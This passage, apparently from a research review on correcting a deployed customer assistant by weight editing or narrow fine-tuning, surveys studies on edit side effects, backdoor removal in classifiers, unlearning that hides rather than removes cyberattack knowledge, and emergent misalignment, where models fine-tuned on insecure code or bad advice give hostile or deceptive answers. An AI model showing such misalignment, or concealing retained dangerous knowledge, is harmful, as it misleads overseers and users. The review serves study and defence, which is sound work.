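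They treat the low scores as a quirk of the dataset. For a customer assistant, the quirk is realistic, because people often complain about a late delivery before they ask about the warranty. The score also depends heavily on the training code. A second implementation of LocFT-BF, in a standard fine-tuning library, scored 41.8% in Qwen and 71.5% in LLaMA3-8B without any added text. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to details such as whether the loss is averaged over tokens or over samples.

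Fine-tuning all the weights generalized even better, at 87.6% on ZsRE in LLaMA3-8B. But it cut the average score on general tasks from 57.3% to 40.4% in that model, and from 44.8% to 16.1% in Mistral. Qwen showed no such loss on ZsRE, so the team's description of full fine-tuning as too destructive doesn't hold for every model.

A more serious gap for anyone making a narrow change is that the study doesn't measure what fine-tuning does to neighbouring facts. Yang and colleagues replaced the usual locality score with the average score on general tasks, which they consider a stricter test. But a model could keep its scores in mathematics and translation and still start saying that the cheaper pump has a five-year warranty. The 99% figures therefore show only that fine-tuning installs facts reliably.

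### Editing and training the same layer

LocFT-BF and the methods compared with it mostly change different layers, so those tables can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the layer. The closest direct comparison comes from image classifiers. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with a backdoor that made them assign one particular class to any image carrying a faint Firefox logo. They then tried to remove the backdoor by editing or by retraining, allowing each the same 3% loss of overall accuracy.

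The edit is a rank-one update like ROME's. The key comes from an image with the logo and the value from the same image without it, so the edited layer should respond to the marked image as it would to the clean one. The retraining updates only the last convolutional layer, which comes before the output layer. In the table, "attack success" is the share of images with the logo that the model still misclassifies.

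| Repair and number of cleaned images | CIFAR-10: accuracy, attack success | ImageNet: accuracy, attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7%, 99.9% | 69.1%, 87.2% |
| Retraining the last convolutional layer, 1 | 90.8%, 73.1% | 66.0%, 79.9% |
| Retraining the last convolutional layer, 20 | 91.6%, 13.2% | 68.4%, 21.9% |
| Editing the final layer, 1 | 92.9%, 2.6% | 67.9%, 3.0% |
| Editing a layer chosen by the method, 1 | 93.7%, 1.3% | 66.8%, 1.6% |
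| Editing a layer chosen by the method, 20 | 93.6%, 0.3% | 68.8%, 0.1% |

With one image from CIFAR-10, switching from retraining the final layer to editing it cut attack success from 73.1% to 2.6%. Editing a better layer lowered it only slightly further, to 1.3%, so most of the benefit came from the editing method. The gap between methods was smaller on ImageNet with a different logo, where editing the final layer with one image left attack success at 15.2% and retraining on 20 images left it at 20.2%.

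Tests on a skin-lesion classifier gave a similar result. The classifier had learned to rely on coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of harmless lesions, and its accuracy was 26 points higher on images with patches than on those without. Retraining on 20 cleaned images reduced the gap to 11.5 points but lowered accuracy on the clean images from 61.5% to 53.0%. Editing the final layer with ten cleaned images reduced the gap to 4.5 points and lowered that accuracy only to 60.0%.

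Retraining might have done better with more tuning, since the paper gives one learning rate per group of datasets and mentions no search for a better one. On Waterbirds, retraining with ten images raised the worst group's accuracy only from 62.9% to 63.1%, while the edit raised it to 69.2%. Kirichenko and colleagues gained 18 points on the same measure by retraining the true last layer on balanced held-out data. The networks differ, but this suggests that retraining can work if it has more samples. The edit's advantage is clearest when a developer has only a few samples.

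The backdoor also suits editing unusually well. The classifier already handles the clean image correctly, so the edit only has to make it process the marked image the same way. The five-year warranty, however, is new information for the assistant, and there is no clean version of the prompt from which to copy the right activations.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues go further and argue that adding something new damages a model, because part of the new key can lie outside the span of the stored keys. This looks wrong, because a component at right angles to every stored key can't change any of their outputs. AlphaEdit protects old facts by restricting its updates to such directions. The hard part of adding a new fact is finding the right value and getting it to carry over to other prompts.

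Their rule for choosing a layer measures how much each layer contributes to the difference between the model's predictions for the marked and clean images. It picked the best layer in 9 of 12 classifiers, a better record than that of the gradient rule Pasichnyk tested, though 12 classifiers is a small sample.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also compares fine-tuning and MEND on the same layers, in this case the last three of InternVL3.5-8B, a model that reads both images and text.

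| Test | Fine-tuning | MEND |
|---|---|---|
| Edited question | 100% | 94.8% |
| Rephrased question | 100% | 93.1% |
| Related questions about the same image | 26.0% | 70.9% |
| Unrelated text questions unchanged | 56.5% | 96.4% |
| Other questions about the same image unchanged | 17.6% | 19.8% |

Fine-tuning looks better in the first two rows, but the next two show that it learned the answer without much of what follows from it and changed nearly half of the unrelated answers. MEND's advantage required first training its editor network for 20,000 steps with a loss that rewards both generalization and locality. The fine-tuning took ten steps, and its loss had no term to protect other answers. Adding replay or a divergence penalty might close some of the gap.

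Gu and colleagues also varied the layers while keeping a MEND-style editor. On related questions about the same image, the score was 70.9% for the last three layers, 75.0% for layers picked by causal tracing and 76.3% for layers picked separately for each request. The other scores changed by less than three points, and not always in favour of the picked layers. The paper labels this test as Gemma3, but the first row repeats the InternVL3.5 results exactly, so it is unclear which model was tested. Changing the layers moved the related-question score by about 5 points, compared with 45 for changing the method. Editing the last layers worked slightly worse than editing the picked layers, and fine-tuning the last layers without protection worked much worse.

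### One example and a strict limit on damage

Most of these tests use prompts close to the ones the model trained on. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a harder test. The developer supplies one simple example per behaviour, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and the test uses more natural text, such as a paragraph about Mauritius that leads up to the name of its capital. Examples can also show bad behaviour that the model should learn to avoid. The six datasets cover facts, stereotypes, gender bias and difficult grammar, with between 20 and 1,000 behaviours each.

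Many words could reasonably come next in a paragraph, so a change counts as successful if the target word's probability meets a threshold. The model must assign at least 20% probability to the right capital, or at most 0.1% to a stereotyped word. Separate passages test whether the change affects cases it shouldn't, for example by describing a city in the same country that isn't the capital.

The task also limits the damage before any comparison begins. An edited model $p_\theta$ qualifies only if its average loss on general text $G$ stays within a tiny factor of the original model's:

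$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{G}[-\log p_\theta(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_{G}[-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)]} \le 1 + \epsilon.$$

Hewitt and colleagues used values of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 for $\epsilon$. If the original loss is 2.3, the middle value allows it to rise by 0.00023. This limit is strict, but it applies to the average loss, so an edit that doubled the loss on one text in 10,000 and left the rest unchanged would just pass.

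In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, LoRA adapters did better than both full fine-tuning and MEMIT. Every method needed a long search over its settings, which is another reason to distrust comparisons that tune only one of the methods.

The best results came from an unusual architecture, the Backpack. It stores several "sense vectors" for each word, about 800,000 in all, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of them. Training about ten of these vectors per example improved the success rate by 4.8%, compared with 0.3% for the next-best method. The researchers then used the small edited Backpack to correct GPT-J, which is 35 times larger. At each step they added the change in the Backpack's scores to GPT-J's own:

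$$z = z_{\text{GPT-J}} + \left(z_{\text{edited}} - z_{\text{original}}\right).$$

Under the strictest limit, this method improved GPT-J's success rate by 4.1% without changing GPT-J's weights, while fine-tuning GPT-J itself improved it by 1.0%.

These gains look small next to LocFT-BF's 99%. The models are older and smaller, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from the task. Getting a model to use a fact in a paragraph without measurable damage elsewhere, as the heating company needs, is much harder than teaching it to complete one sentence.

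### One edit or thousands, a fact or a habit

In 2021, Mitchell and colleagues defined model editing as changing a model's output using a single pair of input and desired output. Benchmarks have since moved to thousands of edits, and a method's rank on them can be a poor predictor of how well it makes a single edit.

With one sample, there are no earlier edits to overwrite, and depth-first and breadth-first training are the same procedure, so the jump from 75.3% to 99.7% disappears. In the single-edit tests of *The Mirage of Model Editing*, FT-M and ROME performed almost equally under the strictest scoring. The method that Gu and colleagues propose does well on single edits, but its score falls to almost zero after ten in a row, a weakness it inherits from MEND.

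For a single fact, the methods differ little in how reliably they change the answer to the requested prompt, because a developer who still sees the old answer can train for a few more steps or compute a stronger update. They differ more in whether the new answer holds when the prompt is reworded and in how they affect nearby facts. Bulk benchmarks measure the effects on nearby facts poorly or not at all, and they often omit retrieval, which is another alternative to these methods.

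ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit can't edit habits, so the realistic choices are a steering vector, a weight edit along a direction, and training on samples. Training did nearly as well as Astra's hand-built edit on the looping Qwen model, but much worse than a rank-one edit on the backdoored image classifiers. One difference is that a backdoor has a clear trigger, so the edit can act on the trigger alone, while a verbal tic or a loop can start almost anywhere.

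No published test in this group covers the heating company's situation, which is fixing one fact and one habit in a deployed assistant for seven months. The bulk results would matter more if the company had two hundred corrections instead of two. It should then keep all the samples and retrain the original model on them together.

### Does the old answer go away?

An edit can make a model output "five years" while the old answer, "two years", is still stored in the model. Researchers sometimes call such an edit superficial, because the old answer can return when the prompt changes.

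Some masking is likely whenever an edit changes only one place. Suppose several layers together give "two" a lead of 5 over "five" in the final scores, and an edit in one layer adds 8 to "five" when the key for "Tern 2" is fully active, so "five" leads by 3. In a long chat where the customer writes only "my pump", the key might be half active. The edit then adds only 4, and "two" leads by 1 because the other layers still favor it. Real models seem to have this kind of redundancy, since Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

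Training only the output matrix can only mask the old answer, because the final vector fed into it stays the same. Training layer 22 leaves the layers below it unchanged, but it does change the input to the layers above it.

The best evidence on masking comes from unlearning. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through unlearning on WMDP-cyber, a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The figures here come from 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study. The test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some of the 23 unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to pick a letter. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the written answers. In 14 of the 23 models,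 the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had known before unlearning.

A right answer can rank first because it sounds more plausible than the others, so this test alone could overstate how much knowledge the models retain. The interventions provide stronger evidence. For two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, the unlearned model's activations shifted in one common direction whenever it processed a cybersecurity question. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Subtracting a single direction can't supply the answers to hundreds of questions, so the model must still have contained them. In a few other models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the answers.

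The hiding took two main forms, according to 新智元. Some methods created something like a backdoor, in which cybersecurity text sets off a disturbance that scrambles the rest of the computation. These methods looked most successful on the ordinary test. In others, including gradient ascent, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers and was then suppressed just before the output. The training had amplified neurons that are active on all kinds of text, typically to between 3 and 50 times their normal strength.

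Weight changes may remove more than this. *PISCES*, the method in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), breaks MLP vectors into interpretable features and deletes those tied to a concept. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, it cut accuracy on the target concept to as low as 7.7% and improved resistance to recovery by up to 38% over earlier methods. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspect that knowledge often comes back because most methods ignore the embedding layer, which turns incoming tokens into vectors. They propose an addition that edits this layer too.

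Unlearning is a harder test than the heating company faces, because someone may work for days to extract instructions for a cyberattack, but nobody will attack an assistant to learn an outdated warranty. For a temporary repair, a masked fact is good enough if it stays masked in ordinary use. The company can check this as the researchers did, by comparing the probabilities of "two years" and "five years" as complete answers across many old chats, including long ones and ones that never give the pump's full name. The repair is most likely to fail in chats where "two years" is almost as probable as "five years".

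## What side effects have been found, and why do they occur?

An edit can correct what a model says about the Tern 2 heat pump's warranty and still damage its answers on unrelated topics. Some early edits left a model unable to write a coherent sentence. Newer methods mostly avoid that, but narrow fine-tuning has its own side effects, which the usual tests can miss.

### When one edit broke the model

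In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to add to GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. The edited model produced gibberish and scored close to chance on three standard tests.

Researchers applied each edit in the CounterFact dataset to a fresh copy of the original model and measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity passed 1,000. Single ROME edits collapsed GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama-2-7B in 21. In the worst Llama-2 case, perplexity rose from 37 to 7,751, and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68% to 0.1%.

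In the two GPT models, the subjects of the destructive edits were mostly single common words at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". In Llama-2, they were usually names ending in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr." The edited layer had changed far more in the collapsed Llama-2 model than in a normally edited one.

The study doesn't explain why this happens, but ROME's formula allows a modest correction to cause a much larger change elsewhere when the edited key is unusually short. The formula divides the update by $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$, which is small for a short key. For example, if $C$ is the identity and $k_* = (0.1, 0)$, the output for the key $(1, 0)$ changes ten times as much as the output for the edited key.

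Locality scores didn't reliably detect the collapse. One edit that wrecked GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score, while another that left the model almost unharmed scored zero. Measuring perplexity on a few dozen sentences did detect it, and this takes so little compute that the heating company could do it after every edit.

After ROME edited 107 ordinary facts in a row, Llama-2-7B had almost the same perplexity and test scores as before. The same edits ruined the model when made with MEND or a constrained form of fine-tuning. With the 107 hardest facts, all four methods tested ruined it.

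*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four editing methods on eight tasks, including mathematics, dialogue and summarization. With ROME, scores fluctuated but gradually fell as edits accumulated. MEND and MEMIT usually did more damage when they inserted more facts at once. KN, which alters neurons linked to a fact, brought every score close to zero with one edit.

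The paper that introduced RECT attributes the side effects to edits that change the weights too much and overfit to the new facts. RECT keeps only the entries of an update that are largest relative to the weights they alter, and sets the rest to zero. It kept over 94% of the editing performance and reduced the damage, but it did much worse in a later study with a newer model.

### Do small edits hit fragile directions?

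That study, by Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, also offers a geometric explanation for the damage. Take the vectors that a layer produces on $n$ inputs, subtract their average and put them side by side in a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions $u_k$, each with a singular value $\sigma_k$. The layer's signal along $u_k$ has a typical size of $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit moves the vector by $c_k$ along that direction, the relative change is

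$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

Suppose $n$ is 10,000 and an edit moves the vector by 0.01 along each of two directions. The first direction has a singular value of 500, so its signal has a typical size of 5. $R_k$ is then 0.002, and the change is negligible. The second has a singular value of 0.5 and a typical size of 0.005, so $R_k$ is 2, which means the change is twice the size of the normal signal. Real layers have even weaker directions. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the singular values ranged from 505 down to 0.00012.

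Distortion from repeated edits can add up. In the worst case, every edit pushes the same way along a weak direction, and 100 edits produce 100 times the distortion of one. If the pushes had random signs, the total would typically be only about ten times that of one edit.

The theory assumes that some directions carry very little signal, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay fixed as edits accumulate. However, Ren and colleagues measured the weak directions drifting quickly under repeated editing, and they expect this drift to worsen the damage. They present the theory as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

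The main gap in this explanation is whether a large $R_k$ leads to wrong answers. $R_k$ can be large just because its denominator is near zero, and later layers may ignore a direction with almost no signal. As ROME and MEMIT edits accumulated, a larger $R_k$ was associated with lower reliability, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96. But both tend to get worse with every edit, so they would correlate even if neither caused the other. For AlphaEdit, none of the four correlations was statistically significant.

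The formula also applies to any change in the weights, including ordinary training. Yet LocFT-BF, the fine-tuning method from the previous section, taught 3,000 facts to LLaMA3-8B and barely changed its general scores. So the theory shows where a model might be fragile, but it doesn't yet predict which changes will harm it.

### Retrieval compared with weight edits

Ren and colleagues also compared weight editing with SCR, a retrieval method that stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. The models answered in free text, and another language model judged the answers. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers, after a sequence of edits from ZsRE.

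| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Unrelated questions | Questions that follow from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3% | 3% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RECT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46% | 35% | 8% | 7.6% |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90% | 90% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

The unedited model scores only 15.5% on unrelated questions, so this score must be the percentage of correct answers rather than of answers that match the original model's. AlphaEdit roughly halved the score, while SCR left it unchanged. SCR therefore avoided the damage to unrelated answers that Yao and colleagues found with IKE.

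SCR also did better when each method made only one edit, scoring 85% on the edited questions against 43% for AlphaEdit, the best of the weight editors. It beat every weight-editing method on two sets of facts, and in nearly all tests on a third set, about events, where one change affects several facts. However, SCR slows down every answer because it requires retrieval and longer prompts, while an edit to existing weights adds no delay.

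The edited reasoning model also sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way back to the outdated fact. If the heating company's assistant reasons before it replies, the company should check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Ren and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that weight editing consistently damages a model's core abilities. On mathematics and other reasoning tests, ten edits lowered average accuracy by 2.7 points with ROME and 8.4 points with RECT. After 100 edits, accuracy was close to zero with both methods, and with MEND it was zero after only ten. With AlphaEdit, however, accuracy stayed close to the original model's even after 100 edits.

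The result for ROME looks very different from that of the 107 harmless edits to Llama-2-7B. The two tests used different models and facts. The newer test also required long chains of reasoning, in which a small fault has more chances to spoil the answer.

Other recent editing methods have also preserved general ability. In the comparison by Yang, Tang and colleagues, LocFT-BF, RLEdit and UltraEdit all stayed within 1.5 points of the unedited LLaMA3-8B after adding 3,000 facts. Ren and colleagues tested none of these three, and they added facts one after another, while LocFT-BF trains on all the facts together. Their plain fine-tuning baseline was FT-L, a much weaker version that reached 2% on the reasoning model even for a single edit.

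The two sets of results also measure different kinds of damage. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model kept its skill in mathematics but lost facts. General tests like those used for LocFT-BF can miss this loss.

### Predicting which facts will shift

A developer who knew in advance which facts an edit would disturb could test those first. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a simple way to find them, called CLaRE. It runs a prompt for each fact through the unedited model and records the residual stream at the last token of the subject. It reads the vector at the deepest of the layers that causal tracing links to factual recall, which is layer 9 in Llama-3-8B. The score for two facts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

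$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j) = \frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|}.$$

If the Tern 2 has the vector $(1, 0)$ and the cheaper pump has $(0.8, 0.6)$, the score is 0.8, so the cheaper pump is at risk.

To test the CLaRE score, Baser and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, edited one fact in each pair, and measured how far the model's output scores moved on the other. They did this with five editing methods. The rank correlation between CLaRE and the measured shift was 0.86 to 0.92 in GPT-J and 0.80 to 0.88 in Llama-3-8B. GradSim, an older method that compares gradients, reached 0.39 to 0.47 in Llama-3-8B. For each fact, GradSim must store a gradient as large as the model, while CLaRE stores about 16 kilobytes.

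These correlations may be too high. A layer-by-layer comparison in the same paper, apparently on the same pairs, gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama-3-8B at the same layer. The researchers also chose pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, and such pairs are easier to rank than random ones.

The study shows a correlation but doesn't test its cause. Algebraically, a rank-one update changes the output for other keys in proportion to their overlap with the edited fact's key, so the correlation may arise because facts with similar vectors tend to have similar keys.

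An edit can put unexpected facts at risk. Among 11,427 facts tested in GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship scored above 0.7 with 1,257 others. One cluster of closely linked facts covered 397 subjects. *RippleBench* could miss links like these because it ranks topics by how close they are in meaning.

The heating company could compute the score for every product fact it has and test the highest-scoring ones first. But the score can't rank facts about the Tern 2 itself if each prompt begins with the pump's name. The vectors are computed at the name, before the model processes the words about the warranty or the noise level, so they are identical and every score is 1. These scores correctly indicate that a ROME edit puts all the Tern 2 facts at risk, but not which will be affected most.

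### Broad misbehaviour from narrow samples

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues described at the start, GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code after it was fine-tuned to write insecure code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In the standard test, the model answers eight open-ended questions many times. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, by Drake and Eberstadt, puts the rate of misaligned answers at about 50% for GPT-4.1 but only 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) notes that training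 on secure code did not produce this misalignment.

Later work shows that the effect varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ after, its shift is

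$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

The shift is the fraction of the distance to 100% that the rate covers, so a rise from 10% to 28% is a shift of 0.2. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on general tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability.

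Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero result may be due to where the adapters were placed. In 48 of the model's 64 layers, they changed the MLP but not the part that moves information between tokens, so the model may be less resistant than it looks.

In tests by Domingues and colleagues, the eight models trained on insecure code, the original training set, averaged 0.00 on the eight standard questions. The broader test still showed a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, so a developer who runs only the standard questions could miss a real change. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the exact figures could change with another random seed.

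The training method also affects how often misaligned answers appear. In Qwen2.5-32B, Drake and Eberstadt got misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after training LoRA adapters on insecure code, but only 0.3% after training all the weights on the same data. Training all the weights on openly bad medical advice produced a rate of about 20%. Their explanation is that the model already contains a direction for a "misaligned persona", and moving along it is an easy way to fit samples of subtly bad code when few weights can change. When all the weights can change, the model can learn the bad code separately.

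Several experiments support a causal role for this direction. Removing it from a misaligned model cut the rate from 21% to 10%. Adding it to a related model raised the rate to 2.8%, compared with 1.1% for random directions. The effect of adding it is small, so the direction is probably only part of the explanation.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew during training as the loss on the narrow samples fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice and found no run that learned the samples equally well and stayed much better aligned. This is a good reason to stop training once the model reliably gives the desired answer.

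Zhang and colleagues found that training shifts a test prompt's activations in much the same direction as those of the training prompts. The directions match more closely when the test and training activations overlapped before training. CLaRE uses a similar kind of overlap to predict damage from direct edits.

The heating company plans to train on correct, polite answers, so its risk is probably small. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on good answers to the same prompts and found almost no shift. But Zhang and colleagues saw some broad misalignment even after training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, though less than after training on the most downvoted ones.

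### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning samples. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model and its original version. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer residual stream vector from the fine-tuned model's, then averaged the differences across the texts.

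The average differences revealed what each model had learned. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. When the researchers translated its difference vector into likely words, the top ten included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another model had been trained on false baking tips, and adding its own average difference to it made it answer unrelated requests with recipes.

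An AI agent that saw this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models after at most five prompts to each. A similar agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. So anyone who has both sets of weights may be able to work out what a developer changed.

A constant difference in activations on all text acts like an unintended steering vector. The likely cause is overfitting. If every sample is about baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations toward baking on all text. When Minder and colleagues replaced this part of the activations with the original model's values, three models predicted their training texts less well, but two of the three predicted ordinary web text better. The difference had therefore done some harm, although predicting web text less well is much less serious than giving a customer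 a wrong answer.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data reduced the traces. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents helped a lot, and with equal numbers of each, the agent mostly failed to identify the subject. However, the models then learned the intended facts less well, especially Llama-3.2-1B. Ordinary chat-tuning, which uses varied data, left few or no traces to begin with.

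Mixing in other data did much less to reduce emergent misalignment. In models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice, adding unrelated chats lowered the misalignment rate only slightly, and the subject of the advice affected the rate far more. The choice of added data may explain part of this, because *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that mixing in carefully selected safety examples was the best defence tested. A divergence penalty also cut misalignment by about 95%, but made it hard to teach the model anything far from its original behaviour.

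### Removing a concept during training

Another remedy is concept ablation fine-tuning. The developer first finds directions in the activations that stand for an unwanted concept, and collects them as perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of a matrix $V$. During training, the software replaces each activation $h$ at the chosen layers with

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h.$$

This deletes everything along those directions, so the model can't lower its loss by using the concept there and has to fit the samples in some other way. The developer switches the deletion off after training. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method cut misalignment caused by training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in a Mistral model.

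The method works only if the developer has found the right directions, and deleting them can remove something the task needs. Minder and colleagues deleted the five difference vectors while training three models on false facts, but this reduced the traces only modestly, and the agent's grades improved in just one model.

Suppressing a direction during training can even increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona direction. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%, and in the 7B model it rose from 24% to 50%. Random directions caused no such rise. The experiment tested steering away from a direction, which isn't the same as deleting it.

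*BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests a related method that penalizes a model for strengthening a fixed set of internal features linked to misalignment. This cut misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the trained task, but the misalignment returned when training continued for long enough, apparently through other features or layers.

### Does training only the output layer do the same?

None of these fine-tuning experiments answers that question, because they changed many layers. Drake and Eberstadt put adapters on all the linear layers or trained every weight. Domingues et al. and Zhang et al. also used LoRA adapters inside the model. Minder et al. wrote in a discussion of their early results that most of their models were LoRA fine-tunes that left the output matrix unchanged.

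Last-layer fine-tuning in the strict sense can't produce the traces that Minder and colleagues measured, because it leaves the activations on any given text unchanged. It can still produce a similar bias in the output scores. If the average final vector $\bar h$ isn't zero, a weight change $\Delta W$ shifts the average scores by $\Delta W\,\bar h$. In the earlier three-word example, one training step on the Tern 2 sample changed the scores by $(-0.67, 0.76, -0.09)$. If $\bar h$ were $(0.5, 0)$, the score for "five" would rise by 0.38 on average across all text, and the score for "two" would fall by 0.34.

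Emergent misalignment is harder to rule out. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a new output matrix alone stopped Llama 2's harmful answers, so training that matrix on bad samples might also make a model less safe. No direct test of this on a language model has been found.

The closest tests to last-layer fine-tuning train whole blocks near the end of a model. *Behemoth* (2026) taught a small transformer made-up facts, then edited them by fine-tuning every possible subset of its six blocks. Training the last block alone preserved the other facts best when only attention was trainable, while training the first and last blocks together was best when only the MLPs were trainable. Training all the layers or all the MLPs worked better for making the model forget a whole type of relation.

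*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) removed facts from Llama-3.2-1B. Updating one late layer lowered the model's usefulness score from 2.90 to 2.85, while updating four early layers lowered it to 2.05 and removed less of the unwanted knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), training LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics lowered its general score from 66.9 to 64.2. Freezing only the bottom layer kept the score at 66.1, with about the same gain in mathematics.

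These results suggest that changes to early layers cause much of the general damage, which favours training late layers. But late-layer training can still change unrelated answers, as it did in InternVL3.5-8B. Researchers have directly tested retraining the output layer alone in classifiers, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that it lowered average accuracy. If the heating company trains only the output matrix, it should still test answers on other subjects, including some of the open-ended questions that researchers use to test for emergent misalignment.

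## Can the change be removed, and does it last until then?

A side effect that customers discover after release does less harm if the heating company can undo the change the same day. The company also wants to remove both repairs in seven months, when the newly trained model arrives, and needs them to keep working until then. A change is easiest to remove when it is stored separately from the model's weights, and hardest when several changes have been made to the same weight matrix.

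### Switching off, detaching and restoring

The sizes in this table are for LLaMA3-8B, stored at two bytes per number.

| Change | How to undo it | What the developer must have kept | Does the original come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Stop adding it | Nothing | Exactly |
| Separate adapter or side memory | Detach it | Nothing | Exactly |
| Rank-one edit to a down-projection | Subtract the stored update | 18,432 numbers, or 37 kB | Up to rounding, if no later edit depends on it |
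| Any edit to a down-projection | Put the old matrix back | 117 MB | Exactly, but later edits to that matrix go too |
| Last-layer fine-tuning | Put the old output matrix back | 1.05 GB | Exactly, if the other layers are unchanged |
| Any change to the weights | Reload a checkpoint | 16 GB | Exactly, but every later change goes too |

Even an exact removal may not undo the change's effects on a chat already in progress, because the steered answers are still in the conversation and serving software usually keeps the activations it computed for them. The company should therefore test the removal in new chats.

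A developer can remove a whole side memory as cleanly as a steering vector, but removing one edit from a memory that holds many is harder. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, which keeps a codebook beside one frozen layer. Each entry has a key (an activation recorded when the model made a mistake), a trained value and a radius. If a new activation falls within the radius of its nearest key, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer runs as usual.

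When two nearby mistakes need the same answer, GRACE widens the radius of the existing key instead of adding another. On one question set, 1,000 edits were stored under 137 keys, so deleting a key would undo about seven edits on average. When two nearby mistakes need different answers, GRACE shrinks the older key's radius and adds a new key. If the developer later deletes the newer key, the older key's radius stays small, so some questions it used to correct will get the original model's answer.

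WISE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one down-projection matrix $W$ and edits only the copy, $W'$. For a key $k$, the model uses the copy when $\|(W'-W)k\|$ exceeds the smallest value seen for any edited prompt. Dropping the copy restores the original model. But the copy combines all the edits, so removing a single edit would mean training a new copy without it.

GRACE's edits are easier to remove than WISE's, but they carry over less well to rephrased questions. After a single edit to LLaMA-2-7B, GRACE gave the new answer to 36% of rephrased questions and WISE to 92%. After 1,000 edits, the figures were 8% and 72%. Both methods left unrelated answers unchanged throughout. Both did far worse in the stricter test described earlier, where the models wrote freely.

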